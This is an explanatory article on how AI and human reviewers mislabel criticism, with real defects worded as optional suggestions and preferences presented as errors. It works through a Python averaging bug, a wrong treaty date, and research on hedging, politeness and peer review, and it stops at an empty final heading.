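# Mislabeled criticism in AI feedback: errors presented as suggestions and preferences presented as errors

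## What are the two errors in labeling a criticism?

When an AI system comments on an essay, computer program or plan, some of its remarks report mistakes and others express opinions or preferences. Often the user has only the wording to tell them apart, and the wording can mislead in two ways. An **understated defect** is a real, checkable flaw that the critic words as an optional suggestion or a matter of taste. An **overstated preference** is a preference that the critic words as if it were a flaw the user must fix.

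A criticism is checkable if someone can show that it is true or false by a standard the user accepts, such as a test, a source or a stated requirement. A preference rests on what the critic likes, and a competent person could choose differently without being wrong. Expert judgment falls between the two, because reasons and experience can support it but no agreed test can settle it. For example, *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) notes that even expert code reviewers disagree about design and maintainability.

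### A function and a sentence

A programmer wants a function that averages the last n readings in a list called `x`, or all of them if there are fewer than n. The function returns `sum(x[-n:])/n`. In Python, `x[-n:]` picks out the last n items, and `sum` adds them. If the readings are 4 and 6 and n is 3, the function should return 5. It returns 3.33 because it divides the total, 10, by 3 instead of by the number of readings, 2.

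The slice raises no error. On Python's bug tracker, a contributor named akira (2017) quoted the source code responsible. When a slice starts at a negative position, Python adds the length of the list to it, and if the result is still negative, Python starts from 0. Here −3 + 2 gives −1, so the slice starts from 0 and returns both readings. When there are only k readings and k is smaller than n, the function returns k/n of the true average, which here is a third of it after one reading and two thirds after two. The result is correct from the third reading on, so a programmer who tests the function only on long lists will see nothing wrong.

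The name `x`, however, doesn't affect the number the function computes. Someone else might have called the list `readings`, which is longer and more descriptive.

The other piece of work is a student's essay on the end of the First World War, which includes the sentence "The Treaty of Versailles was signed in the Hall of Mirrors in 1918." The date is wrong, because Germany and the Allied powers signed the treaty on 28 June 1919. The sentence is also in the passive voice, which is not a mistake, though a critic might prefer "Germany and the Allied powers signed the Treaty of Versailles". The UNC Writing Center's handout *Passive Voice* lists the idea that the passive is a grammatical error among common myths, and says the passive is useful when the writer wants to emphasize the thing acted upon, here the treaty. The handout also notes that passives can leave readers unsure who did what, so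 a teacher has a reason to suggest the active voice but not to mark the passive wrong.

Suppose a reviewer swaps the labels. The reviewer writes "you might consider handling short lists" about the function and "you may want to revisit the date" about the essay, which are both understated defects. The reviewer also overstates two preferences, writing that "x is an incorrect variable name" and that "the passive voice here is an error".

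The programmer may take "handling short lists" for an extra feature that can wait, and leave the function alone. Every average from too few readings then comes out wrong (too low, if the readings are positive), and whoever uses the number gets no warning. The student who reads "revisit the date" as a remark about emphasis leaves the wrong year in. Experiments would be needed to find out how often people pass over softened criticism.

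Presenting a preference as an error wastes effort and can do further harm. Python lets callers pass a value by parameter name, so if other code calls this function with `x=`, renaming x breaks that code. The student who obeys the remark about the passive rewrites the sentence in the active voice and may well carry "1918" into the new version. The student may also learn a rule that does not exist. In *Long live the passive voice*, a post on the Canadian government language site Our Languages, an experienced writer complains that grammar checkers challenge every passive with "Passive voice, consider revising", and fears that new writers will treat the matter as black and white and change their sentences blindly. This is one writer's worry, not a measurement, but it suggests that flagging every passive may be enough to turn even a softly worded suggestion into a rule.

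Human reviewers made the same mistake before AI did. *Meta-Reviewing for ACL-ARR (EMNLP)*, a post about overseeing peer reviews in language-technology research, includes the complaint that reviewers conflate a paper's weaknesses with requests and suggestions. The reviewing guidelines it quotes reserve "weaknesses" for problems such as errors in proofs or reporting only the best run. A reviewer who lists "more experiments would be nice" as a weakness is presenting a preference as an error.

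### Four things one wording can express

"Consider renaming x" and "consider checking the divisor" have the same form, so a user who went by form alone would give them equal weight. But they differ in the kind of claim they make, in confidence (how likely the critic thinks the criticism is to be correct), in severity (how much harm the flaw does if it is real) and in demand (whether the critic calls the change required, advised or optional).

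| | "Consider renaming x" | "Consider checking the divisor" |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of claim | Preference: either name works | Checkable: the stated purpose and one run settle it |
| Confidence | Modest, if the claim is that other programmers would like the new name better | Near certainty, once the critic has run the function on 4 and 6 |
| Severity | No effect on the result; at most a moment's delay for a reader | A wrong average whenever the list holds fewer than n readings |
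| Demand | Optional | Required before anyone relies on the function |

A criticism's epistemic status consists of the kind of claim it makes and how well the evidence supports that claim. Severity and demand are separate from epistemic status, though people constantly confuse them with it, and some programming tools keep them apart by design. *Messages categories*, a page in the manual for the Python code checker Pylint, distinguishes kinds of claim by putting errors and conventions in different categories. Bandit, a security checker for Python, reports severity and confidence in separate fields. This makes sense because a suspected security hole can be grave if real, even when the evidence for it is weak.

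A reviewer can show whether a comment demands a change without relying on its wording. Google's *Critique* describes a review tool in which each comment starts as "unresolved", which means that the programmer has to address it. Reviewers can mark a comment "resolved" if they intend it as optional or informational. If a reviewer types "consider renaming x" and forgets to mark it "resolved", the tool will list the suggestion as a required change.

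Google's *How to write code review comments* shows how easily the four are confused. It recommends labels for what it calls severity, but the labels mostly grade demand. "Nit" marks a point of low severity that still carries a demand: "Technically you should do it, but it won't hugely impact things." "Optional", or "Consider", is defined as "I think this may be a good idea, but it's not strictly required", where "I think" and "may" lower the confidence and the rest lowers the demand. By this convention, a programmer would take "consider checking the divisor" to mean that the correction is not strictly required. Labels are still useful because, as the guide points out, programmers may otherwise read every comment as mandatory.

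Researchers who study AI reviewers also use categories, but these do not always separate the four. *Bigger Isn't Always Better (2026)*, a comparison of language models as code reviewers, defines each finding by its place in the code, a type (such as bug or best practice), a severity, a description and an optional fix. The definition has no field for confidence or demand. Pereira and her coauthors have AI judges sort useful review comments into two groups. The first is for comments that identify the defect listed in the benchmark. The second, "Valid Suggestion", includes stylistic improvements, the handling of edge cases and correct reports of other defects. Under that scheme, the divisor bug would count as a suggestion, like the renaming of x, if it were not the listed defect. This does no harm in a benchmark, which uses the group only for counting, but a reviewer who gave the programmer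 the same label would understate the defect.

### What a hedge does

A hedge is wording that weakens a statement, such as "might", "perhaps" or "consider". In *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, an overview of hedging in academic prose, Hyland (2005) says writers hedge either because they are not committed to the truth of a statement or because they do not want to express that commitment flatly. A student who reads "the date may be wrong" cannot tell which reason applies. Hyland found that writers hedged to be exact about uncertain results, to protect their reputations in case a claim failed, and to show respect for readers, and he concluded that it is often impossible to identify a single motive for a given hedge. The frequency of hedging also varies by field. In his count of 56 research articles, philosophers used 18.5 hedges per thousand words and physicists 9.6, so a "perhaps" that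 a philosopher would hardly notice may stand out to a physicist.

The philosophers Benton and van Elswyk argue in *Hedged Assertion* (2020) that hedges such as "I think" and "perhaps" weaken a speaker's commitment by conveying that the speaker does not know. Part of their evidence is that "Jane left the party, perhaps, but I don't know" sounds fine, while "Jane left the party, perhaps; indeed, I know this" sounds odd. If they are right, a reviewer who has looked up the treaty and writes "perhaps this should be 1919" misleads the student about the evidence, even if the intention is kind. A polite hedge of the sort Hyland describes works between colleagues because they can recognize the claim behind it, but a student who does not know the date cannot.

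"Consider" works differently from "perhaps". Benton and van Elswyk discuss only declarative sentences, and "consider checking the divisor" is an imperative. It doesn't literally assert anything about the divisor, so the programmer has no claim to test. "The divisor may be wrong for short lists" makes a tentative claim.

Hedging a real defect is therefore not always an error. Suppose the reviewer has read the function without running it, and writes, "The divisor may be wrong when the list is short; try it on 4 and 6 with n set to 3." The hedge reflects the reviewer's actual uncertainty, and the remark still treats the point as a question of fact and gives the programmer a way to settle it. A remark understates a defect only if its wording presents the flaw as an option or a matter of taste.

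### False alarms, missed flaws and harsh remarks

A **false alarm** is a checkable criticism of a flaw that does not exist. "The function crashes when the list has fewer than n readings" is a false alarm because Python slices don't raise an error when the list is too short. Another is "the signing took place in a railroad car, not the Hall of Mirrors", from a reviewer who has confused the Treaty of Versailles with the armistice. AI reviewers produce false alarms too, and *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers? (2026)* warns that more elaborate prompts can make a model criticize correct code more.

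A false alarm can be hard to tell from an overstated preference. "The passive voice here is an error", read strictly as a statement about grammar, is false, so one could file it as a false alarm. A practical test is whether correcting the label makes the remark acceptable. Reworded as "I would prefer the active voice here", it becomes an honest comment that the student can take or leave. The claim about the crash is false under any label, and the reviewer has to withdraw it. *PremiseCheck (2026)*, a system for checking the facts in peer reviews, relies on a related distinction. It treats a comment as wrong when one of its premises is false, and acknowledges that this does not hold for errors of judgment.

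Sometimes the reviewer never finds the flaw, so there is no label to correct. If the reviewer calls the averaging function fine, better wording cannot fix the review. Reviewers often miss flaws this way. The best systems that Pereira and her coauthors tested found about a third of the known defects. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, found 8.1 percent of them, even though the judges rated 78 percent of its comments useful.

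One review can combine a missed flaw with a false alarm. *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance (2026)* describes a programming course in which students could mark AI feedback as good or poor. In seven of the messages they marked poor, the model had found no issue although the tests were failing, and in four it named a wrong issue and missed the real one. Students rated very few messages, so these counts can't show how often such errors occur. In three other messages marked poor, the feedback was correct and the student went on to use it, so a user's displeasure doesn't prove that a criticism was wrong.

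Harshness is a separate fault from mislabeling. "Anyone who had tested this would know the divisor is wrong" is rude, but it is true and leaves no doubt that the flaw is real. Google's guide contrasts a bad and a good version of a review comment. In the bad version, the reviewer asks why the programmer used threads (parts of a program that run side by side) when there was "obviously no benefit". In the good version, the reviewer explains that the threads add complexity without any performance gain that the reviewer can see, so the code should use a single thread. The good version is at least as clear about what has to change, so a reviewer can be polite without understating a defect.

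*TADDLE* (Duan and Li, 2026) likewise separates tone from truth. It sorts the faults of AI-written peer reviews into six categories, including misreadings of the paper, dismissive or belittling language, and "subjective double standards", which is the closest to the overstated preference. None of the six covers a real flaw that the reviewer words too gently. Two annotators independently labeled the same 90 reviews and agreed almost completely on which were hostile, scoring 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Readers can see hostility in the text, but they may not learn that "You might consider handling short lists" describes an error until someone runs the function.

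## Which criticisms can be checked, and against what?

Running the function is enough to check the remark about short lists, but many criticisms are about things that can't be run. Most checkable criticisms of code and essays can be judged against one of five standards.

| Standard | Example of a criticism | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Running the code | "The function returns 3.33 for the readings 4 and 6 when n is 3." | Call the function with those values |
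| A source | "Germany and the Allied powers signed the treaty in 1919, not 1918." | Read the date on the treaty |
| Arithmetic or logic | "You date the treaty to 1918, but you also write that it came seven months after the armistice of November 1918." | Count the months |
| A stated requirement | "The assignment asks for three sources, and the essay cites two." | Read the assignment and count |
| An adopted convention | "Our style guide bans one-letter parameter names, and this function has two, `x` and `n`." | Look up the rule and read the names |

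Checking a criticism often takes more than one standard. Running the function shows that it returns 3.33, but that answer is wrong only because the programmer wanted the average of the available readings. If the programmer had wanted missing readings to count as zero, 3.33 would be correct. A critic who has seen the code but doesn't know its purpose can report what the function does, but can only guess whether that is a bug. Similarly, counting the months proves that the student's two statements about the treaty can't both be true, but the critic needs a source to tell which one is wrong.

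### How a preference becomes checkable

"I'd rather you called the list `readings` than `x`" is a preference. If the programmer's team adopts a style guide that bans one-letter names, a reviewer can cite the rule, and anyone on the team can confirm that `x` breaks it. Similarly, if a teacher writes "use the active voice" into a marking rubric, anyone with the rubric can check the student's sentence about the treaty against it.

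A style guide or rubric only lets a reader check whether the work breaks its rules. If a style guide forbids the variable name `x`, a reviewer can correctly say that `x` breaks the guide, but the rule doesn't make `x` a worse name, and the team could have adopted the opposite rule without error. A teacher whose rubric penalizes the passive can truthfully write "you lose a mark here for the passive", but "the passive is a grammatical error" is still false. The rule also has to be precise. Under the rule "names must be descriptive", two reviewers can still disagree about whether `vals` is descriptive, and a rubric that awards points for clear prose does little to settle whether a given sentence is clear.

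Suppose an AI reviewer tells a programmer who works alone that the name `x` violates a large company's naming rules. This may be true, but the programmer never agreed to follow those rules, so the violation is no reason to think the code has a flaw. If it were, a critic could turn any preference into a defect by finding a style guide that included it. Because style guides contradict one another, the same name could also be both required and forbidden.

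People can accept a standard without saying so. A student who enrolls in a course agrees to the teacher's rubric, even if the student dislikes it, and anyone who writes about 1919 accepts that the dates should be right. A critic who doesn't know which conventions the user follows can make the remark conditional: "If your team uses this guide, the name `x` breaks it." The user can check that against the guide, and the critic hasn't claimed that the user did anything wrong.

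### Usage rules that readers overlook

Rules of English usage are a harder case, because handbooks state them as if everyone had adopted them. In "The Phenomenology of Error" (1981), the writing teacher Joseph Williams argued that readers enforce many of these rules only when they are looking for errors. A teacher who expects mistakes in student essays finds them, but may overlook the same mistakes when reading a journal article for its content.

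Williams demonstrated this on his own readers by putting about a hundred errors into his article and revealing them at the end. The article appeared in *College Composition and Communication*, a journal for writing teachers, who should be good at spotting errors. In Language Log's *Even more Phenomenology of Error*, a linguist jokingly pretends to be furious that a respectable journal printed something so "riddled with errors".

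*Connecting Dots* (2009), a blog post by a teacher who follows Williams, summarizes how he distinguished errors by their effects. Some make a sentence ambiguous, some give offense, and others depart from established usage without troubling most readers or making the text less precise. A critic can show that a sentence is ambiguous by writing out its two meanings, but can only cite the handbook against a departure that troubles nobody. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, from about the same time, observes that professional writers often break handbook rules and that their writing doesn't necessarily suffer.

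Readers absorbed in the student's essay might miss the wrong date, "1918", so Williams's trick doesn't prove that every error readers miss is harmless. Once they see the treaty, they will agree that the date is wrong. But if they see a handbook rule that requires "that" instead of "which", they may fairly ask why it matters. A critic who calls such a "which" an error therefore needs some reason to think that the writer or the writer's audience follows that handbook.

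### Expert judgment

Some criticisms, such as "This argument needs a stronger counterexample," can't be settled by a document or calculation but are more than preferences, because people can give good or bad reasons for them. Suppose a student disputes the idea that harsh peace terms lead to another war, and offers the Treaty of Frankfurt as a counterexample. Germany took Alsace and part of Lorraine from France in 1871, and the two countries then stayed at peace for 43 years. A historian calls the example weak because they went to war again in 1914. A reader can check the dates against sources, but historians can only argue about whether 43 years of peace count for more than the war that ended them.

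The status of the remark also depends on which claim the student is disputing. If the claim is that harsh terms *always* lead to another war, one exception refutes it. The historian can deny that Frankfurt is an exception but can't logically ask for a stronger one. If the claim is only that harsh terms *tend* to lead to war, the strength of each example matters, and someone has to judge it.

A programmer can reject the suggested name `readings` without giving a reason, but a student who rejects the historian's remark that way may leave a weakness that other readers will notice. A judgment can also become easier to check over time. "This code will be hard to maintain" is partly a forecast, and a year of maintenance will provide evidence about it.

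In *ReviewScore*, a study of the signs of a bad peer review, Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025) had three graduate students independently rate the points made in reviews of ten machine-learning papers and explain their ratings. When a student objected that a reviewer had misunderstood the paper, or had asked something the paper already answered, at least one other student usually agreed. When the objection was that a point was minor, unclear or out of scope, the other two mostly disagreed. Three students are too few to measure the size of the gap, but its direction makes sense, since anyone can check the paper for the answer to a question, while deciding that a point is minor takes judgment.

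### Taste and faultless disagreement

In *Faultless Disagreement*, a paper he presented in 2003, Max Kölbel calls a disagreement faultless if two people believe opposite things and neither has made a mistake. It seems that people can disagree in this way about matters of taste, such as whether chocolate ice cream is delicious, but if they disagree about whether a room contains 25 chairs, at least one of them is wrong.

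When a reviewer calls `x` a clumsy name and the programmer disagrees, a short argument appears to show that one of them has made a mistake. Believing something false is a mistake, and the programmer believes something false if the name is clumsy, while the reviewer does if it isn't.

Kölbel replies that truth is relative to a perspective, and that people make a mistake only when they believe something that isn't true from their own perspective. Perspectives can differ about whether ice cream is delicious, but not about the number of chairs, because whether someone is right to call ice cream delicious depends partly on how that person reacts to it. On this view, the programmer and the reviewer really contradict each other about `x`, and both can be right.

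Zouhar's *In Search of Faultless Disagreement* examines three notions of disagreement and argues that none gives defenders of faultless disagreement what they need. Reviewers don't have to settle this debate, however. Even if one of the two must be mistaken about `x` in a way nobody could ever discover, the reviewer has no mistake to show the programmer, and so shouldn't call the name a defect.

Kölbel also points out that a dispute about taste can involve an ordinary mistake. In his example, a man judges one film star prettier than another because he has forgotten what the other looked like. A reviewer might likewise prefer the name `readings` because they wrongly believe that Python forbids one-letter names. The programmer can show the reviewer that this belief is false, though the preference itself isn't an error.

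In *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste*, Lasersohn (2005) studied the language of taste, mainly through the words "fun" and "tasty". He avoids calling what is fun or tasty a matter of opinion, because people have opinions about facts too. Someone who tastes a chili and says that it contains pork is giving an opinion, but whether it does is a matter of fact. Similarly, a critic who labels "the date looks wrong to me" as an opinion could mean that they are unsure of a fact or that the date is a matter of taste, and the student needs to know which.

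Lasersohn also rejects the simple theory that "tasty" means "tasty to me". If it did, two people who said "the chili is tasty" and "no, it isn't" would not contradict each other, just as one person who says "I'm a doctor" does not contradict another who says "I'm not a doctor". So a reviewer who changes "`x` is a clumsy name" to "I prefer `readings`" gives up part of the original claim. The new version is safer, but it gives the programmer less reason to discuss the name. Little is lost if the criticism was a pure preference, but more can be lost if it was an expert judgment, because discussion would bring out the reasons for it.

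### The "I find" test

The verb "find" offers a quick test for matters of taste. Kennedy and Willer (2016) note that "Kim finds Lee fascinating" is natural English and "Kim finds Lee vegetarian" is not, although "Kim considers Lee vegetarian" is fine. In *Judgment Ascriptions* (2009), Sæbø reports the intuition behind such examples, that it makes no sense to take a subjective attitude to something that is or isn't a fact no matter who is asking. He adds that this intuition is still far from an explanation.

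A reviewer can try the test on a draft comment. "I find this clumsy" sounds natural, and "I find this returns 3.33" does not, so the remark about 3.33 is probably a statement of fact. But the test has several weaknesses:

- "Find" can also mean "discover". A tester may well write "I find that the function returns 3.33", so the test works best with "find" followed by a thing and an adjective.
- Expert judgments pass as easily as preferences. "I find the counterexample weak" is natural, but the student shouldn't treat it like a remark about a favorite color.
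- Some sentences pass because only part of them is subjective. "I find this wrong date distracting" is natural, and the date is still wrong.
- A critic can word a fact as taste. "I find the date a little off" sounds natural too, and it is an understated defect.

Because of the last weakness, a reviewer has to state the flaw as plainly as possible before applying the test. "The essay gives 1918 and the treaty gives 1919" can't follow "I find" in the sense that expresses taste. Lasersohn saw little reason to expect any straightforward linguistic test to identify subjective words. He considered testing whether a word can take a phrase with "for", as in "roller coasters are fun for Mary", but "John baked a cake for Mary" has the same form, and baking isn't subjective. He concluded that people may have to argue over such words case by case.

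### Comments that mix fact and taste

One might object that if linguists can't reliably separate fact from taste, the line is too blurred for anyone to label comments by it. Reviewers often use words such as "inefficient", "misleading" and "unclear", which both describe and evaluate the work. Even plainly factual words such as "vegetarian" have uncertain boundaries. In Kennedy and Willer's example, Kim calls Lee vegetarian because the only animals he eats are oysters.

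Nobody disputes that Lee eats oysters, only whether a vegetarian can. Once people agree on that, they can say whether Lee is a vegetarian. Similarly, a team that adopts a style guide can check whether `x` breaks it. The line between errors and preferences is therefore unclear partly because it lacks a standard that the people involved could set.

For much of the rest, a critic can split the comment. "This function handles short lists badly, and you should fix it before release" contains at least four statements:

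- The function returns 3.33 for 4 and 6 when n is 3. (Run it.)
- The programmer wanted 5. (Read the stated purpose.)
- Lists with fewer than n readings will occur in use. (Look at the data, or ask the programmer.)
- The problem is serious enough to delay the release. (This is expert judgment.)

The programmer can now confirm the bug and still disagree about the release. Someone who thought the deadline mattered more might have rejected the original comment entirely.

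Ryu and colleagues automated this kind of splitting for peer reviews. They divide each review into *questions*, *claims* (criticisms without a supporting reason) and *arguments* (criticisms with one). A question is "misinformed" if the paper already answers it, and a criticism is misinformed if it is false or has a false premise.

For each argument, a language model writes out the conclusion and the premises, including any the reviewer left unstated. The model translates them into formal logic, and a separate program checks whether the conclusion follows. If it doesn't, or if the model judges that the result misrepresents the reviewer, the model tries again, up to ten times. Human annotators then rate the truth of each premise from 1 to 5, using the paper, the work it cites or their own knowledge. Under the strictest rule, an argument passes only if every premise scores at least 3.

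When the model made only a single attempt, it sometimes changed the status of a criticism. One reviewer had suggested that the authors could have used one prompt instead of several, and said it would be interesting to see the effect on cost and performance. The model's single attempt turned this suggestion into a demand, concluding that the authors *should* have tried it. With the checks, the model concluded only that the alternative would have been interesting to evaluate. Over the whole set, annotators rated the faithfulness of single attempts at 2.9 out of 5 and that of checked versions at 4.5.

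The final collection has 657 points, made up of 143 questions, 92 claims and 422 arguments with 1,748 premises. In the main part of the study, 15 graduate students worked in groups of three on reviews of 40 papers. They judged 26.4 percent of the questions and 15.2 percent of the criticisms to be misinformed. Ryu and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance:

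| Type of review point | Median agreement across the five groups |
|---|---|
| Questions | 0.554 |
| Arguments | 0.457 |
| Claims | 0.392 |
| All points | 0.489 |

These figures are only moderate, even though the students had already rechecked the points on which they differed. Agreement was lowest for claims, where the reviewer had given no reasoning to examine. Some of the disagreement arose because checkable facts can still be hard for non-specialists to check, not because the categories are unclear. Agreement ranged from 0.254 to 0.663 across groups, and Ryu and colleagues trace most of the disagreement in the groups that agreed least to annotators whose own research was less relevant to the papers.

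Splitting also helped language models agree with people. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whole arguments, its agreement with the students was 0.12 on another scale where 0 is chance. When the researchers combined its ratings of separate premises, agreement rose to 0.40. GPT-5's agreement rose from 0.18 to 0.35. Both models started with low agreement, but the gains support the reply to the objection, since a comment that is hard to judge as a whole can have parts that are easier to judge.

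Some parts remain matters of judgment after the split. The three students rated the extracted premise "The approach is obvious" 4, 4 and 5, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 rated it 2. The students rated the claim that a paper's findings were "somewhat trivial" 3, 4 and 4, while two Claude models each rated it 2. Ryu and colleagues attribute 36 percent of the disagreements between models and people about claims to value-laden wording or missing reasons.

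Their scheme has no type for such remarks. It sorts criticisms by whether the reviewer gave a reason, so "the findings are trivial" and "the paper reports no error bars" both count as claims, which annotators have to rate for truth. The students' similar ratings of "somewhat trivial" show that people can agree on an evaluation, but agreement doesn't give them a way to check it.

### Objective and evaluative segments

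*ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025) separates fact from opinion in reviews. It defines an "objective segment" as a passage that is about the paper's content, shows how the reviewer understood it, and can be verified from the paper. An "evaluative segment" is a subjective judgment of some aspect of the paper, such as "The mathematical derivations are hard to follow".

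A passage can be objective in this sense without looking like a statement of fact. In a sample review that Rao and colleagues analyze, the reviewer asks whether the authors can compare their method with a more recent one. The request implies that the comparison is missing, which can be checked against the paper. The comparison was already in the appendix, so Rao and colleagues count the request as an incorrect objective segment.

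Rao and colleagues had GPT-5 find and check the objective segments in 4,244 reviews written before the release of ChatGPT, all of papers accepted at two machine-learning conferences. It found about nine segments per review, and on average judged 88 percent of them correct at one conference and 81 percent at the other. The model also had to read the authors' replies, because a reviewer who wrote that an experiment was missing may have been right about the draft even if the authors added the experiment to the final paper. Similarly, a comment on code that "the divisor is wrong" becomes false once the programmer corrects the divisor.

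There is little evidence that GPT-5 did this well. Two annotators repeated the check on ten reviews. Their correctness scores correlated at 0.43 with each other, and at 0.38 and 0.41 with GPT-5's. The annotators also started from the segments GPT-5 had picked, so they tested whether it could verify statements of fact, not whether it could tell them from opinions.

Rao and colleagues tested the evaluative side on 110 reviews in which other researchers had marked the negative judgments by hand. GPT-5 found all the words they had marked, but it marked so many others that only 17 percent of its selection matched theirs. Rao and colleagues explain that their own definition also includes questions, requests and suggestions with a negative tone. If so, much of the mismatch arises because the two research teams define opinion very differently, which gives some support to the objection about blurred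 lines.

They also measured whether reviewers backed up their negative judgments, and told GPT-5 that suggestions generally need no evidence. That rule is reasonable for "consider renaming x", but under it "consider checking the divisor" would also count as well supported, even if the reviewer had given no reason to think the divisor was wrong.

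## What do writers do when a criticism is softened?

A reviewer who has run the averaging function and knows that the divisor is wrong may still write "consider checking the divisor" to be polite. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson attribute this kind of politeness to people's concern for "face". In their theory, as Bonnefon and Villejoubert explain in *Communicating Likelihood and Managing Face* (2005), positive face is the wish for other people's approval, and negative face is the wish to act without being imposed on. Disapproval threatens the first and an instruction threatens the second. Hedging is one way to soften such threats.

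Criticism of someone's work usually expresses disapproval ("the divisor is wrong") and imposes a task ("fix it"). A critic can soften either part, saying "the divisor may be wrong" to sound less certain or "you might want to change the divisor" to make the task sound optional. But people also use these words when they really are unsure or the change really is optional, so the programmer can't tell whether the critic is being polite or means them literally.

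The theory also predicts that critics will hedge most where hedging does the most damage, because pointing out a serious flaw threatens face more than pointing out a trivial one. Status matters too. Bonnefon and Villejoubert describe a subordinate who is certain that a superior has made a mistake but hedges to avoid being rude. The superior takes the hedge for real doubt and keeps the mistaken belief. They suggest that leaders who hear only hedged corrections may become overconfident, but they didn't test this.

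### Tact or doubt?

Readers might be able to allow for politeness themselves. To test this, Bonnefon and Villejoubert gave 112 students at Leeds University Business School statements such as "You have probably made a big mistake", each from a named speaker. The students rated how well each probability from 10% to 100%, in steps of ten, fitted what the speaker had in mind. Four of the eight statements were criticisms or impositions, and the other four were neutral predictions, such as that Scotland would have a major snowstorm the following week. The table shows the average best-fitting probability.

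| Word | Neutral prediction | Criticism or imposition |
|---|---|---|
| "Possibly" | 58% | 70% |
| "Probably" | 67% | 80% |

The students gave hedged criticisms a higher probability, but 70 percent is still far from certainty. Bonnefon and Villejoubert had considered a stronger prediction, that readers would almost ignore a hedge on a criticism, but they acknowledge that the results don't support it. On these figures, when a reviewer who is certain of a bug writes "possibly", even readers who expect some tact will underestimate how likely the bug is.

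However, the comparison isn't entirely fair. Nobody can be sure about next week's snow, but a speaker may well know that you have made a mistake, so the students had a reason other than politeness to give the criticisms higher numbers.

In *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), Bonnefon and Villejoubert avoided this problem by changing only the bad news. They asked 810 adults in France to imagine their family doctor telling them they would "possibly" suffer from deafness soon, and to imagine the same about insomnia, which was about as common in France. The participants rated the percentages as before, then said whether the doctor had used the word out of uncertainty or tact. Sixty percent chose tact for deafness, compared with 17.4 percent for insomnia.

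| How participants read "possibly" | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor is unsure | 57% | 55% |
| The doctor is tactful | 71% | 74% |
| All participants | 59% | 67% |

The 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure about both conditions gave them almost the same probability, 57 percent for insomnia and 56 percent for deafness. This suggests that people judge worse news to be more probable mainly because they suspect the speaker is being tactful. The evidence isn't conclusive, because participants gave their explanation after their ratings and may have chosen one that fitted those ratings. But *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory* cites further studies in which people who thought a speaker was being polite or cautious took the chance of a bad outcome to be higher than stated, even when the speaker had given a number.

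The programmer is in a worse position than the doctor's patients, who all knew that deafness is bad news. "You might consider handling short lists" doesn't sound like bad news, so the programmer has no reason to suspect that the criticism has been softened.

Readers can also make the opposite mistake. If a reviewer with a vague suspicion writes "there is possibly a security hole here", a programmer who reads "possibly" as politeness will think the hole is more likely than the reviewer does.

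### Suggestions that referees mean as requirements

Academic journals ask other researchers, called reviewers, to report on a paper before publishing it. Authors usually have to satisfy the reviewers, so it matters whether a reviewer's "suggestion" is optional. Paltridge (2017), in *The Discourse of Peer Review*, examined this in reports for *English for Specific Purposes*, a journal he was editing when he collected them. His first analysis covered 95 reports, and 45 of the reviewers also completed a questionnaire. The book covers 97 reports.

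Paltridge counted the requests for changes and sorted them by whether their literal meaning matched what the reviewer wanted. "Reanalyze your data" is direct. "Research question 1 has not been dealt with in the paper" is indirect, because the reviewer phrased a request as a statement. The table gives requests per 500 words (some of the direct figures come from subtraction).

| Type of request | Direct | Indirect | Total |
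|---|---|---|---|
| Directions | 2.0 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Suggestions | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Requests for clarification | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Recommendations | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Nearly two thirds of the requests were indirect, and Paltridge argues that authors should read many of them as orders. A reviewer who writes "It would be worth citing a more recent volume" most likely expects to see the citation in the next draft, and one who "recommends" a thorough rewrite is telling the author to do one. But Paltridge inferred these intentions from the text and the setting rather than asking the reviewers about each remark, and the counts don't show how many authors misunderstood the requests.

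They also mix two kinds of indirectness. The remark about research question 1 leaves out the instruction but plainly states a flaw that the author can check by reading the paper. The remark about the more recent volume mentions no flaw and makes the change sound like a bonus. Only the second kind can understate a defect, so the share of disguised flaws must be smaller than the share of indirect requests.

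Reviewers gave the most directions, 8.5 per 500 words, when they recommended accepting a paper, and most of these were direct. When they recommended rejection, they gave only 0.8. One reason is that a rejected paper doesn't need a list of corrections. But one reviewer admitted finding it hard to say "reject" even when a project was "fundamentally flawed". This reviewer usually lists the problems and then encourages the author to revise and resubmit, without being sure that revision can solve them. An author who believes the encouragement could spend months on a paper the reviewer thinks can't be fixed.

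The same phrase can also mean different things to different readers. According to a guide for authors cited by Paltridge, a British reviewer who writes "I would suggest" very often means that the change is required, but a Dutch author would read it as optional. "Please consider" causes the same confusion, according to the guide. Google uses the label "Consider" for optional changes, which matches the Dutch reading.

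An author who treats every suggestion as an order, to be safe, will end up following preferences as well as corrections. When Paltridge proposed a book based on his doctoral thesis, a reviewer asked whether it was "really necessary" to present one concept of genre in such detail. Paltridge took the question as an instruction and removed a whole chapter. He may have been right to, but how much detail a book needs is a matter of judgment. Softened criticism can therefore contribute to both labeling errors, because some readers skip real defects while others have learned not to trust the word "suggest" and treat everything as a defect.

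Authors sometimes read too much into plain wording as well. In a later chapter on publishing, Paltridge tells of a friend whose first journal submission came back with a request for major revisions. She thought this meant rejection and left the article in a drawer until her supervisor told her it was good news.

How much reviewers soften criticism depends on the field. Hyland studied 150 reviews from leading applied linguistics journals and found that directness was rare. Hyland and Jiang report in *This work is antithetical to the spirit of research* (2020) that the reviewers put praise before criticism, hedged their overall verdicts and asked questions instead of stating objections. Hyland and Jiang point out that people who study language for a living may write gentler reviews than others. Paltridge describes a study of medical journals by Kourilova, who found more blunt criticisms than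 hedged ones. The reviewers Paltridge studied also hedged much less than academics do in published papers, so much of their softness must have come from indirect requests and praise. Applying the proportions from applied linguistics to other kinds of review would be a mistake.

Blunt criticism isn't always clearer, either. Hyland and Jiang collected 850 extracts that authors posted on a website for harsh reviews. Almost a quarter attacked the authors' competence. "The authors are amateurs" contains no hedge, but the authors can't tell from it what to fix.

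### What students make of "maybe"

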